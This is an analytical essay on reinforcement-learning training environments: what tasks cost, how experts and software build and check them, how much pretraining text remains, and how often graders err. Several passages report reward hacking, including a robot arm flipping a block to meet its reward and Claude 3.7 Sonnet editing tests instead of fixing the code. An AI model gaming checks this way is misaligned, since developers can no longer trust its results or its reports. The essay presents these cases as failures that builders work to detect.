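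Margins are a rough version of the price test for a bottleneck, in which a price far above cost suggests scarcity. Mercor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs such as contractors' pay, rose from about 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026. That is modest for a company free to charge as much as customers will pay, which suggests that experts are not in desperately short supply. But the margin rose while new competitors were entering the market, which would normally push it down. Micro1 reportedly earns a margin of 80–90% on finished data that it can sell to several customers, mostly because extra copies cost so little. Halluminate's claimed revenue comes to more than $5 million per employee. If that is accurate and payments to outside experts do not absorb most of it, a small team that can make good environments is earning far more than its own labour costs.

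### Why quality control sets the pace

Barber and Denain's interviewees said the main limit on supply was the difficulty of making more tasks without lowering their quality, rather than money or a lack of experts. One founder said this difficulty kept the company from serving more of the customers who wanted to buy, and so from earning more revenue. Researchers at AI developers, who are buyers and have no reason to promote the sellers' work, made the same complaint.

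Suppose a company wants to train a model to match a firm's supplier invoices against its bank statements. A contract accountant writes the instruction, prepares the files, works out the correct answer and lists what a good submission must contain. Engineers build the software around the task. A supervisor then decides whether the result is fit for training.

The supervisor first has to check that the accountant did the work. A contractor can paste the assignment into a chatbot and submit the output, which will look tidy but may be wrong. The task will probably also lack the awkward details that made a real accountant worth hiring. If the reference answer is wrong too, training rewards the chatbot's mistake and penalises correct attempts. This is hard to detect by reading, so someone with similar knowledge may have to redo part of the work. One researcher told Barber and Denain that paying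 contractors was not enough, and that the difficult part was motivating them and verifying what they did.

A second accountant may then attempt the task blind, with only the instruction and files that the model will receive. If the two answers match, the task is possible and the reference answer is probably right. If they differ, the instruction may be ambiguous or either accountant may have made a mistake, and somebody has to find out which. A blind attempt can double the expert time spent on a task, and resolving a disagreement adds more.

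The grader takes longest to get right. Builders run a model on the task many times, check the high-scoring attempts for cheating, fix the grader and repeat, often for many rounds. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and Kourabi, 2025) describes an older example of a flawed reward from robotics. Researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for raising the red block's bottom face, but the arm turned the block upside down. The measurement was accurate, but the researchers had not anticipated that the arm could raise the face this way. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025, sometimes edited the tests in a coding task instead of fixing the program.

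Patel and Kourabi report that Anthropic greatly reduced reward hacking in its next generation of models by improving environments, clarifying the scoring and monitoring for cheating. Barber and Denain's interviewees still ranked reward hacking as their top concern, even though models had become less prone to it over the previous year. A more capable model may exploit a grader that a weaker one could not, so graders have to be checked even after the environment is sold.

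Office work makes all of this harder because few of its products can be checked as definitively as with a pass-or-fail test. One task in a Halluminate benchmark asks for corrections to a contract document while the terms of the deal are changing. The model gets 160 files, 21 emails and four sets of meeting notes. It must work out which instructions are the latest and leave alone the provisions that shouldn't change. Anyone checking the grader must also work out which changes are correct. Practising deal professionals wrote and reviewed the benchmark's 88 tasks. The best of the seven frontier models tested averaged 51%.

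*Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a start-up that pays professionals to rebuild their own jobs as simulations, then grades both a model's result and how the model reached it. Plato says grading the process stops a model from scoring well by gaming the test. This may rule out some shortcuts, such as skipping a required approval, but Plato must then correctly define acceptable conduct as well as a correct result.

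The software also has to work. One researcher complained to Barber and Denain that a great many environments are useless because people use AI to throw together buggy copies of websites. Patel and Kourabi list less visible requirements. The environment has to respond quickly so that the model isn't left waiting in the middle of a rollout, survive crashes, and run many copies at once without letting one attempt interfere with another. A task that takes several hours leaves more time for something to go wrong.

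This is why a bigger budget helps only slowly. Suppose a company's contractors write 100 tasks a week and its reviewers can properly check 40. If it hires another 100 contractors, it still gets 40 properly checked tasks a week, plus more unchecked ones. It needs more reviewers, who must know a profession and have a sense of what is difficult for current models. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees thought the best people for the job were probably those who create benchmarks that others use, which is a small group. In *Feeding the machine*, Edwin Chen, Surge's founder, dismisses other vendors as "body shops" that substitute quantity for quality. He is describing competitors, but *The data industry is still immature*, by tomwong001, reports at second hand that Chinese developers also find suppliers' work rather poor and usually prefer to build their own.

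### The case against cheap tasks

A developer pays for a task once, but pays for computation every time a model attempts it. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) argue that the computation costs so much that it makes little sense to save money on tasks. Mechanize, a start-up that builds RL environments, published the piece on its website in August 2025.

They start from the length of a rollout. Frontier tasks at the time took about 100,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Epoch AI had found transcript lengths growing about fivefold a year, so they expected 500,000 tokens a year later. For the cost, they used the $15 per million output tokens that the developer xAI charged customers for its Grok 4 model. One rollout would then cost $7.50. With 64 rollouts in a group, as in the training of DeepSeek-R1, the total is:

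500,000 × ($15 / 1,000,000) × 64 = $480

In one estimate, a developer is assumed to use each task five times across research and production runs, which brings the cost of computation to $2,400 per task. If the task cost $100, computation would make up 96% of the $2,500 total. Paying $200 for a better task would raise the total by only 4%, so it would be worthwhile if the model learned just over 4% more from it.

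Each number in the calculation is open to doubt, and changing one at a time moves the result a long way.

| Change to the assumptions | Computation per task |
|---|---|
| None | $2,400 |
| 100,000 tokens per rollout | $480 |
| Computation costs a third of the customer price | $800 |
| 16 rollouts in a group | $600 |
| 512 rollouts in a group | $19,200 |
| One use | $480 |
| 25 uses | $12,000 |

The customer price is the right measure if a developer is short of chips and could sell the same chip time to customers. If it has spare capacity, the right measure is what it pays for the chips, which is lower. The calculation also prices the whole transcript as written tokens, although the model only reads some of a coding transcript, such as file contents and command output, and developers usually charge less for tokens that are read. Group sizes do vary this much in published experiments. A task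 could be used more than five times if a model practises on it repeatedly within one run, or fewer if the model's successor finds it too easy.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated a lower cost of $10 to $1,000 for a hard software task. It assumed 100 to 1,000 rollouts, and Mechanize's total of 320 falls within that range. Most of the disagreement is therefore about the cost of a rollout, which Redwood put at $0.10 to $1 and Mechanize at $7.50. A commenter under Redwood's post thought its estimate was too low by a factor of 10 or 100, and suggested something like 100 training steps with about 100 rollouts each. At Redwood's prices, those 10,000 rollouts would cost $1,000 to $10,000. That may be too high for a single task, because developers usually spread the rollouts in each step over many tasks.

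Even an accurate figure for computation would not determine the right price for a task. That also depends on how much more a model learns from a dearer one. Suppose that learning from a task grows in proportion to its price raised to a power a, between 0 and 1, and that a developer divides a fixed budget between buying tasks and training on them. It learns most from the budget when:

best price per task = [a / (1 − a)] × computation per task

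If a is 0.5, doubling the price yields 41% more learning, and the developer should pay as much for the task as for the computation, $2,400. If a is 0.1, doubling the price yields only 7% more, and the best price is about $270. The prices that Barber and Denain report, $200 to $2,000, would be best if a were between about 0.08 and 0.45. On this model, the best price does rise in proportion to computation, as Mechanize claims, provided a stays the same. But Erdil and colleagues do not estimate a or anything like it, so their argument cannot show that tasks should cost thousands of dollars instead of hundreds.

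Mechanize also has an interest in the answer. Erdil and colleagues conclude that developers will move from tasks made by software or crowds of low-paid contractors to tasks made by full-time specialists, and they end by advertising for software engineers to build them. Dataconomy reports that Mechanize offers salaries of up to $500,000 and is said to work with Anthropic.

They forecast that within about a year developers would spend a few thousand dollars per task when training their flagship models. Barber and Denain's range of $200–$2,000, from about halfway through that year, was mostly below this, though it could have risen since. Wu estimates that Halluminate's environments have to double in complexity every six to eight months to remain useful. If prices rose in proportion to complexity, one doubling would have brought the range to $400–$4,000 by the autumn of 2026. The forecast would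 then be about right for the more expensive tasks and too high for ordinary ones. This calculation relies on one seller's estimate, and better tools could let builders add complexity with a smaller increase in cost.

Developers could also be spending less than the best amount on tasks because a good team of task builders takes time to assemble, whereas more computation can be ordered from an industry that already supplies it in enormous quantities. Low spending would then result from a shortage of good teams and wouldn't show that tasks matter little.

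### Whether better environments would speed up progress

Redwood Research argues that the existing rate of AI progress already includes the effect of better environments, because developers have been improving them for some time. Developers are now paying for good environments, but expecting a jump in what models can do would require a reason to think that environments will improve faster than before. The poor quality of current environments is not such a reason, since earlier ones were presumably worse.

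OpenAI's recent history supports this. According to Kourabi and Patel, the company built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of improvement came from post-training and more RL. Extrapolating from that period therefore assumes a steady supply of better tasks. Wu similarly estimates that environments must double in complexity every six to eight months, or grow roughly three- to fourfold a year, to keep challenging frontier models.

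The argument is weaker if spending on environments is growing much faster than the other inputs. Micro1 grew fivefold in eight months, while OpenAI's research computing is projected to double in a year. If good tasks are the bottleneck and their supply is growing at close to Micro1's rate, progress could exceed its earlier trend until another input runs short. But revenue is a poor measure of that supply because it also rises when suppliers charge more or sell more bad tasks, and the interviewees' main complaint was that quality does not keep up with quantity.

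Commenters on Redwood's post raised another possibility: AI models will soon build challenging environments themselves, including most of the software. The supply of tasks would then depend much less on how many contractors a supervisor can manage, though a person or an automated system would still have to check the graders.

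## Environments generated by software

An RL environment consists mostly of programs, data and tests, all of which a coding model can write. If it can write them well enough, developers can make tasks with computation instead of hiring experts. The Chinese developer DeepSeek already uses automation to make tasks on a large scale. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on one of its models, lists about 85,000 tasks in searching, coding and using other software. The same number of human-made tasks would have cost $17 million at $200 each, the bottom of the price range.

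The main methods get a task's correct answer from work people have already done, a fact or working program chosen in advance, or a solution the model writes itself.

### Tasks from people's work

DeepSeek collected millions of past repairs from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Each paired an issue, which reports a fault, with a pull request, which proposes a fix. DeepSeek used simple rules and a model's judgement to remove cases that lacked a reasonable description, a matching repair or tests. An AI agent then installed the software that each project depends on and ran the tests with the programmer's repair in place. DeepSeek kept an environment only if the repair made at least one failing test pass and broke none of the others. This left tens of thousands of environments, at most a few per cent of the original cases.

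Many repairs have no usable description. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* (Jiaxin Zhang, 2026), an overview of this research, describes one solution, a system called R2E-Gym in which a model reads a past repair and writes a problem statement from it. R2E-Gym accepts only repairs of up to 100 lines in up to five files, not counting tests. Small repairs are easier to reproduce, but the limit excludes the large changes that would make the hardest tasks. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes another system, Scale-SWE, which divides the work among three agents that build the environment, write the tests and write the problem statement.

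Records of real product use can supply tasks that no public repository contains. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes how DeepSeek's employees and outside partners use the company's latest model at work and voluntarily send back records and complaints. Software then builds imitations of the business tools that appear in the records, with the same inputs, outputs and restrictions. It also recreates situations in which the model failed, for use in training.

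To build coding environments, DeepSeek selects sessions that were very complex or that the model handled badly, and adds popular public repositories. One agent chooses a starting point and decides what the tests must check. A second builds the environment and removes traces of the solution. Several others attempt the task, and an inspector reviews the environment and their attempts for errors and ways to cheat. If it finds any, a repair agent fixes them and the task goes through the checks again. This automates much of the review that takes human supervisors a long time, but DeepSeek's description doesn't include the cost or the share of tasks that pass the checks.

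### Tasks from a known answer

Builders can also create tasks by breaking a working program. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* describes SWE-smith, in which software alters a project's code so that a test that used to pass fails, and discards any alteration that breaks no test. The original code is then a correct solution, and the test is the grader. One repository can yield hundreds of tasks this way, even if its history contains few suitable repairs. CLI-Gym applies the same idea to command-line work by having an agent break a working system for another model to fix.

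For search tasks, DeepSeek starts with an obscure subject from the web, such as a small museum. An agent looks up facts about the subject and writes a question whose answer is that subject, such as "Which museum did a retired clockmaker found in a former mill?" Several versions of the model then try to answer. A checking agent, which can also search, keeps the question only if the recorded answer is right and all the models' answers are wrong. This removes easy questions and many that have more than one correct answer. The method produced about 50,000 of the 85,000 tasks.

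### Writing a whole application

In *Agent World Model*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5 write 1,000 simulated applications, including online shops, social networks and travel services. People supplied little besides the names of 100 popular websites.

GPT-5 first writes ten tasks for each application, because the tasks determine what the software must do. It then designs a database and fills it with records that make every task possible. Next it writes the tools that another model will use to read and change those records. Finally, it writes code that compares the database before and after an attempt. A judge model uses this comparison and the record of the attempt to decide whether the task was completed. If any code fails to run, GPT-5 receives the error message and tries again, up to five times.

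The average application has 35 tools and nearly 2,000 lines of code. Generation cost about $57 per 100 samples, or 57 cents per application if each sample is one application with its ten tasks.

Generated code can run and still contain bugs. Two models inspected 100 of the applications. One found bugs in 74% of them and judged that bugs made 14% of the tasks impossible, while the other's figures were 83% and 11.5%. Many of the bugs affected only unusual inputs. The same models judged about half the tasks from EnvScaler, a rival system, to be impossible.

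Wang and colleagues then used 526 of the applications, with 3,315 tasks, to train three small open models by RL. They tested the models on three benchmarks that had not been used in the generation.

| Model size (parameters) | Function calls (BFCLv3) | Customer service (τ²-bench) | Real online tools (MCP-Universe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 54.9% → 64.5% | 15.8% → 22.6% | 6.2% → 6.7% |
| 8 billion | 53.8% → 65.9% | 26.4% → 33.5% | 6.7% → 11.2% |
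| 14 billion | 61.3% → 70.2% | 36.7% → 39.0% | 8.4% → 12.3% |

The skills carried over to other software, but mostly on easy tasks. In function calling, the 8-billion-parameter model gained 26.7 percentage points on simple tasks and 1.1 on hard ones. Results also depend on the benchmark. EnvScaler's training raised the same model's customer-service score more, to 39.4%, but lowered its function-calling score to 36.8%. Wang and colleagues suspect that EnvScaler's starting tasks overlap with the customer-service benchmark.

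The often-quoted price of $4 per environment comes from a different kind of system. *AutoEnv* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) generated small text games averaging about 470 lines of code. A coding agent turned a theme into rules, then into a program, which it repaired until it ran. Further checks tested whether the game could produce valid levels and whether skill affected the score. If a weaker model consistently beat a stronger one, the team discarded the game. Of 100 themes, 65 led to a game that passed every check. People had reviewed 25 of the themes, and 80% of those succeeded, compared with 60% of the rest.

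The average cost was $4.12, or about $6.30 per game that was kept if that average includes the failures. Fine-tuning a model with 7 billion parameters raised its average score on six of the games from 17.5% to 25.1%. The team did not use the games for RL or test the trained model on outside benchmarks, so the price is weak evidence of what useful practice would cost in a field such as accounting.

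DeepSeek has tried generating whole environments to train a much larger model. Its agent gathers real data from the web, writes tools for using it, and proposes an easy task with a solution and a checker. It then makes the task harder in steps, revising the solution and checker each time. The solution may use only the tools that the model being trained will have. DeepSeek kept 1,827 environments with 4,417 tasks. RL on these tasks alone substantially improved a fine-tuned version of DeepSeek-V3.2 on three outside tool-use benchmarks, whereas RL on only search and coding tasks did not.

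### When checking is easier than solving

One of DeepSeek's tasks is to plan a three-day trip with no repeated cities, hotels, restaurants or attractions, and with spending limits that depend on the price of the second night's hotel. If there are ten cities, each with 20 hotels, 30 restaurants and 20 attractions, there are about 3 × 10¹⁹ ways to choose a city, a hotel, two restaurants and an attraction for each day. A program can check a finished plan by looking up just 12 places and adding a few prices.

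This asymmetry lets a model create tasks that it usually fails. On 50 of DeepSeek's generated tasks, an experimental version of DeepSeek-V3.2 succeeded on the first attempt 12% of the time, and GPT-5 did so 62% of the time.

But someone or something still has to verify the checker. *Envs-FORGE* (2026) describes a common safeguard: a model writes the instruction, files, solution and tests together, and the task enters training only if the solution passes the tests. This catches many broken tasks, but a model that misunderstands a refund policy may write a wrong solution and a test that accepts it. A task built from a programmer's past repair carries less of this risk, because the model didn't write the solution.

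Another safeguard is to check whether a model can ever solve the task. DeepSeek kept only the tasks in its generated environments that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts. A sound task with a true pass rate of 1% would fail this test 37% of the time, and one with a pass rate of 0.1% would fail it 90% of the time. The filter removes many of the hardest sound tasks along with the impossible ones. Endless Terminals uses a similar filter, which allows a frontier model 16 attempts and removes about half the tasks that reach it. Such checks can also cost far more than writing the tasks. At 10 cents per rollout, the low end of Redwood Research's estimate, 100 attempts cost $10, although some of them may also be used for training.

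Small models can learn from environments that a stronger model has written and judged, as Wang and colleagues showed. The developer of the strongest model has no stronger one to use. Its own model can still build hard tasks when the answer is known or easy to check, but its mistakes on other tasks may go unnoticed.

Without good checks, much of the output is unusable. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) found that models could carry out only 48.6% of the tasks in unchecked, model-written web environments. Simple rules and a single review by a model each missed many of the faults. Training in the unchecked environments worked poorly because faults in the environments often caused the model to fail. *The Training Grounds* (Hanchung Lee, 2026), an engineer's guide to RL environments, identifies the quality of checkers as the bottleneck because generation is already cheap.

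The asymmetry is weak or absent in much professional work. To check whether a research summary has left out an important finding, a reviewer may have to read the same papers as its writer. A legal memo can cite real cases and still give bad advice, and nobody may know for years whether a business strategy was sound. Developers can ask a model to judge such work, but model judges are inconsistent even on easier tasks. When GPT-5.1 judged the same 100 attempts in Wang and colleagues' applications five times each, its verdict changed on about 9% of them, even though it could see what had happened in the database.

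### Similar tasks and simplified software

A model that writes thousands of tasks tends to repeat themes. Wang and colleagues had to remove near-duplicates and cap the most common categories. The resulting applications shared almost no code, but different code can still require the same skill. Looking up an order and changing its address takes much the same skill as looking up a booking and changing its date. The tasks also tend to be too easy. *AutoGym* (2026) notes that models can usually solve tasks that a model of similar ability wrote in a single pass.

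More elaborate generation methods improve training. *Autodata* (2026) compared two ways of generating about 1,300 training examples. On one generated test set, a small model scored 0.630 before training, 0.727 after training on examples from the simpler method and 0.774 after training on examples from an agent-based method. In *Agent-World*, agents fill databases with material from the web and then repeatedly expand them, because the first version is often small and simple. In *SPADE* (2026), RL trains the model that writes the environments together with the model that practises in them, so that the tasks keep pace with the learner.

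Simulated software is also tidier than real software. Wang and colleagues' applications have no pages to click through and assume that the user has already logged in. Real services change their data formats and limit how many requests a program can make, and other people may alter records during a task. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* warns that gains on generated tasks may not carry over. Training on Endless Terminals greatly improved models on its own tasks but helped little on a human-made benchmark, unless the models had first learned from worked examples.

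Some of these collections are open to anyone. Wang and colleagues have released all 1,000 of their applications, and by March 2026 the company Prime Intellect hosted more than 500 environments from outside contributors. Small developers therefore have plenty of material, though they still have to find out which environments work.

### Can generated tasks replace expert-made ones?

Several teams have trained competitive small models mainly on generated tasks. In *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter model matched a 235-billion-parameter model in many areas of two tool-use benchmarks. *QUEST* (2026) claims that its research agents, trained on fully synthetic tasks, approach or surpass closed systems across eight benchmarks.

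DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is the strongest evidence near the frontier. DeepSeek says it did not change its training methods, so essentially all of the improvement from post-training came from better generated data and environments. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, the model scored 90.6% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 89.1%. On the harder Terminal-Bench 4.0, the model scored 31.2% and Opus 5 scored 51.8%. DeepSeek attributes such gaps to scientific tasks that require expert knowledge. Expert-made tasks might close them, but so might a larger model or better pretraining, and DeepSeek did not test these separately.

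Software can therefore do much of the work of writing routine coding and office tasks. People are still needed, because even DeepSeek's pipeline depends on programmers' repositories and on employees who notice when the model fails. For the hardest professional work, the evidence so far supports using generated tasks only to supplement human-written ones.

A direct test would train one copy of a large model on generated tasks and another on expert-made tasks, with equal computation, and compare their results on real work. None of these papers reports such a test. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish what share of their RL tasks is generated by software, how many of those tasks pass checks, or how much generated and expert-made tasks each improve their models. Their spending on outside suppliers suggests that they still value expert-made tasks, but it does not show whether those tasks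 make up most of the training or only its hardest part.

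## How much good training text is left

Software can write practice tasks, but a model can attempt them only after pretraining on trillions of words, most of which people wrote for other people. Developers cannot order more of this text, so their options are to gather a larger share of what exists, select it better, train on it several times, or have a model write more.

### Why more computation calls for more text

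Developers count text in tokens, each about 0.8 of an English word. To learn from one token, a model needs about six operations for each of its parameters, or weights: two to make a prediction and four to work out the adjustments. So:

training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

With a fixed amount of computation, a developer can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot. The usual guide is the Chinchilla law of 2022, which Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, explain term by term:

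loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. Researchers fit the other values to many small training runs. E is the error that remains however large the run, because language is partly unpredictable. The middle term is the error added by having too small a model, and the last term is the error added by having too little text. Enlarging the model shrinks only the middle term, so beyond some point extra computation reduces loss more if it is used to train on more text. In the original experiments, the best balance was about 20 tokens per parameter.

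A model with 70 billion parameters should train on 1.4 trillion tokens, which takes about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. With 100 times the computation, the best choice is ten times the parameters and ten times the text, or 14 trillion tokens. The need for text thus grows with the square root of computation. Training computation has been growing four- to fivefold a year, so the need for text doubles annually, while the web grows by perhaps 10% a year at most.

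Many developers use more text than the rule recommends, because a smaller model is cheaper to run for customers. For the same amount of computation, training on five times the recommended number of tokens per parameter takes about 2.2 times as much text.

### The stock of text

*Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, November 2022) predicted that high-quality language data would run out before 2026. Other researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages could train better models than hand-picked collections, which made far more text usable.

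The revised estimate came from Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?* They took Google's index as a measure of the searchable web: about 250 billion pages, with 7,000 bytes of plain text on each and four bytes to a token. Those central values give about 440 trillion tokens. After allowing for the uncertainty in each, the team arrived at a median of 510 trillion and a 95% range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. (Epoch AI's later summary rounds this to 500 trillion words, but its calculation uses tokens.)

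"Will we run out of data?" (2024) estimates that only 10–40% of deduplicated web text is good enough to train on, but that training on it repeatedly can have the same effect as having three to five times as much text. After these adjustments, the effective stock is about 300 trillion tokens. The paper projects that training sets will use all of it between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028, or about a year earlier if developers overtrain their models fivefold.

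Training sets have kept growing since then. The largest known sets held about 15 trillion tokens in 2024. In 2025, according to the forum essay *Slowdown After 2028*, Alibaba's Qwen 3 used 36 trillion and Meta's Llama 4 Scout used 40 trillion. The increase from 15 to 40 trillion is close to the 2.7-fold annual growth that Epoch AI reported in *AI in 2030*. At that rate, the largest set would reach 300 trillion tokens in 2027. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose too little to show whether the training sets for their 2026 models grew this fast.

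Images and video might add to the supply. In August 2024 Epoch AI estimated that developers would have the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens by 2030, counting text, images, video and repeated use (a quadrillion is a thousand trillion). For example, a starting stock of two quadrillion tokens of text and four quadrillion of images and video would roughly reach the high end if it doubled by 2030 and developers discarded 80% as poor and used the rest ten times.

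The range is so wide partly because nobody knows how many tokens an image should count as. At 22 tokens per image or second of video, visual material adds about 400 trillion tokens. Two months earlier, Villalobos and colleagues had estimated 1,650 trillion. It is also uncertain how far training on video improves a model's language ability.

Other sources are less promising. Social networks and messaging apps may each hold about a quadrillion tokens, but training on private messages would be a serious breach of privacy, and using all of this text would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. Paying people to write is impractical at this scale. Ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

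### Selecting and rewriting

Researchers have no standard measure of text quality. In practice, they consider one dataset better than another of similar size if it trains a better model.

Builders usually remove duplicates first, which waste computation and make a model more likely to memorise text. They then score every page with a classifier, a small model trained on examples of good text, and keep the pages above a threshold. About 85% of the tokens were discarded in building FineWeb, a public collection of web text. Builders also adjust the mixture of sources. In one experiment that Villalobos and colleagues cite, raising the share of web pages in a mixed collection to 40–70% improved the results substantially. In another, adding computer code made up for losing as much as three-quarters of the ordinary text.

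A model can also rewrite a messy page as a clear explanation. The facts still come from the original page, but the wording is new, and training the next model on it may be more useful than training it on the original again.

In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Sedova, Seto and colleagues at Apple (2026) tested how strict the filter should be by changing only its threshold. They scored one web collection with one classifier, took the top 1%, 5%, 10% or 20% as the good text, and mixed it with unfiltered text from the same collection. The top 5% gave the best results for roughly the first 5 billion tokens of training, after which the top 10% did better. At 30 billion tokens, the loss was 2.33 with the top 10% and 2.80 with the top 1%. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 10% and 6% for the correct next token.

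The strict filter did worse because it left so little text. The top 1% held only 26 million tokens, so if it made up a tenth of the mixture, the model went through it about 115 times. The models were tested on the classifier's own training examples, which should have favoured the strictest filter, so the result is fairly convincing. But the models had fewer than a billion parameters, and the experiment does not show whether the text the classifier rates highly is what makes a model useful. It suggests that the amount of "good" text depends on the size of the training run, because a developer with more computation should accept lower-quality pages.

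### Using text more than once

Sedova and colleagues summarise an older rule of thumb that up to four passes over the same data are nearly as good as new data, gains remain worthwhile until about 16 passes, and they end at around 40. That rule applies when a developer repeats all the data. In more than 2,000 training runs, Sedova and colleagues found that developers can make 15–20 passes over scarce text if the rest of the mixture is new. The scarce material included German text in an English mixture and mathematics among general web pages.

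Too much repetition does active harm, because the model memorises the text and predicts new text less well. Larger models do this sooner. Lovelace and colleagues capture the effect by adding a penalty to the Chinchilla law, which in its simplest form is:

penalty = P × extra passes × (parameters / unique tokens)

P is a constant fitted to the training runs. The team tested a fuller version of the law by training models on 500 million unique tokens with 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP of compute. The Chinchilla law, which treats repeated text as new, predicted that 700 million parameters and ten passes through the text would work best. The fuller law predicted 2.2 billion parameters and three passes, and the resulting model was better, with a perplexity of 17.7 instead of 20.4. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among.

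Developers can also make repetition less harmful. Weight decay, a setting that pulls a model's weights towards zero, discourages memorising, and Lovelace and colleagues found that increasing it tenfold cut the penalty from repetition by about 70%. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that combining the predictions of several models gets more out of a fixed dataset.

Weight decay also explains most of the reported advantage of diffusion language models, which learn by filling in randomly hidden tokens, over ordinary models when text is scarce. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, reproduced the advantage with the usual weight decay, where the diffusion model had a loss of 3.60 and the ordinary model 3.88. With strong weight decay, the two were about equal, at 3.48 and 3.42. Hiding some tokens during an ordinary model's training still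 helped, by about as much as having 1.3 times the unique text.

In the 2026 experiments, researchers repeated sets of at most about 6 billion unique tokens, thousands of times smaller than a frontier model's training set. A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* suspected that extra passes would lose value sooner on very large datasets, because these already contain so much repetition. The twentieth explanation of an equation, for example, adds little to the first ten. Another commenter answered that more text still helps with rare subjects, which may come up only once in a hundred billion tokens. Neither had a test at the relevant size, so five passes over 40 trillion tokens may be worth less than the small experiments imply.

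### Text written by models

Language models can generate enough text to train on. OpenAI's models were reportedly generating 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or about 36 trillion a year, which is not far below the amount of high-quality text in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The problem is that a model's output is less varied than the text it was trained on.

Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions a certain rare disease, and a model reproduces that rate exactly. If it writes 1,000 documents, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the disease. If none do, a successor trained only on those documents cannot learn about it, and the successor's own output will cover still fewer rare subjects. Researchers call this model collapse. It is mainly a risk when each model trains on its predecessor's output without enough human text to restore what is missing. Villalobos and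 colleagues cite evidence that more varied data, or a mixture of human and generated text, reduces the damage.

Good synthetic text also takes a lot of computation to produce. Epoch AI considered a model that writes training text for a successor trained with ten times as much computation. By the Chinchilla rule, the successor has about 3.2 times as many parameters, so training it takes 6 × 3.2, or about 19, operations per token for each of the older model's parameters. Writing a token takes about two. To write text good enough for the successor, the older model has to reason at length, which Epoch AI assumed would multiply the operations per token by ten, to 20. Writing the text therefore takes about as much computation as training on it, which doubles the total. Epoch AI called this estimate very speculative. Stanford HAI found in 2026 that synthetic data was still not replacing real data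 in pretraining.

### Sparse models and the end of natural text

The Chinchilla rule comes from dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many newer models are sparse, or "mixture of experts", models, which divide most of their parameters into groups called experts and send each token through only a few of them. Only the parameters used for each token, called active parameters, count in the formula for training compute.

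*Parameters vs FLOPs* (Abnar, Shah and colleagues, 2025) found that sparser models reached a lower loss with the same computation. The best ones had more total parameters but fewer active ones, which left computation for training on more tokens. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) reports the same pattern, and *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) confirms that the best number of active parameters falls as sparsity rises.

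*Slowdown After 2028* uses Abnar and colleagues' results to argue that natural text will run short sooner than the older rule suggests. A model that activates 1 in 8 of its experts needs about three times as many tokens per active parameter as a dense model, and one that activates 1 in 32 needs about six times as many. The essay applies these multiples to a newer measurement for dense models, 40 tokens per parameter, which Meta published with Llama 3. The table shows how much text is needed for two training runs that the essay forecast for 2026 and 2028–2029.

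| Type of model | Tokens per active parameter | Text for 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | Text for 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, original rule | 20 | 115 trillion | 410 trillion |
| Dense, Llama 3 | 40 | 160 trillion | 580 trillion |
| 1 in 8 experts active | 120 | 280 trillion | 1,000 trillion |
| 1 in 32 experts active | 240 | 400 trillion | 1,400 trillion |

Five passes over 40 trillion tokens provide 200 trillion, half of what the sparsest model needs for the smaller run. The larger run would take 14 passes over 100 trillion tokens, which probably wouldn't work well, according to the essay.

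These figures are a long extrapolation, because Abnar and colleagues' main charts show runs of about 10²⁰ FLOP, tens of millions of times smaller than the runs in the table. The table also gives the most efficient amount of text, and a developer can manage with less. In the smaller run, the sparsest model would have about 1.7 trillion active parameters. With only 200 trillion tokens, the same computation could train a model with 3.3 trillion. That model would predict text somewhat less well than the first and cost about twice as much to run, so a shortage of text would make progress more expensive well before stopping it.

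Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that human-written text may run out before 2030 without halting growth in computation, because RL and synthetic data need so little human-written text. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning training used tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems, from which the model generated trillions of tokens of attempts. *Slowdown After 2028*, published in 2025, found no public evidence that RL kept improving models beyond a modest amount of training. Long runs by Khatri and colleagues have since provided some evidence that it does, though with diminishing returns.

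Developers who use RL still need pretraining text, because models with better pretraining gained more from RL in Shen and colleagues' experiments. But they most need people to supply problems with correct answers, in much smaller numbers than the trillions of words of ordinary prose they most needed before.

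## How often labels and graders are wrong, and what the errors do

A problem helps in RL only if its grader accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones. Outsiders cannot check how often this holds for the tasks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train on, because those tasks are secret. The nearest substitutes are public benchmarks, whose builders draw on similar sources, mainly past software fixes and questions from experts. Auditors of several well-known benchmarks have often found far more errors than the builders estimated.

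### Faulty tests in coding tasks

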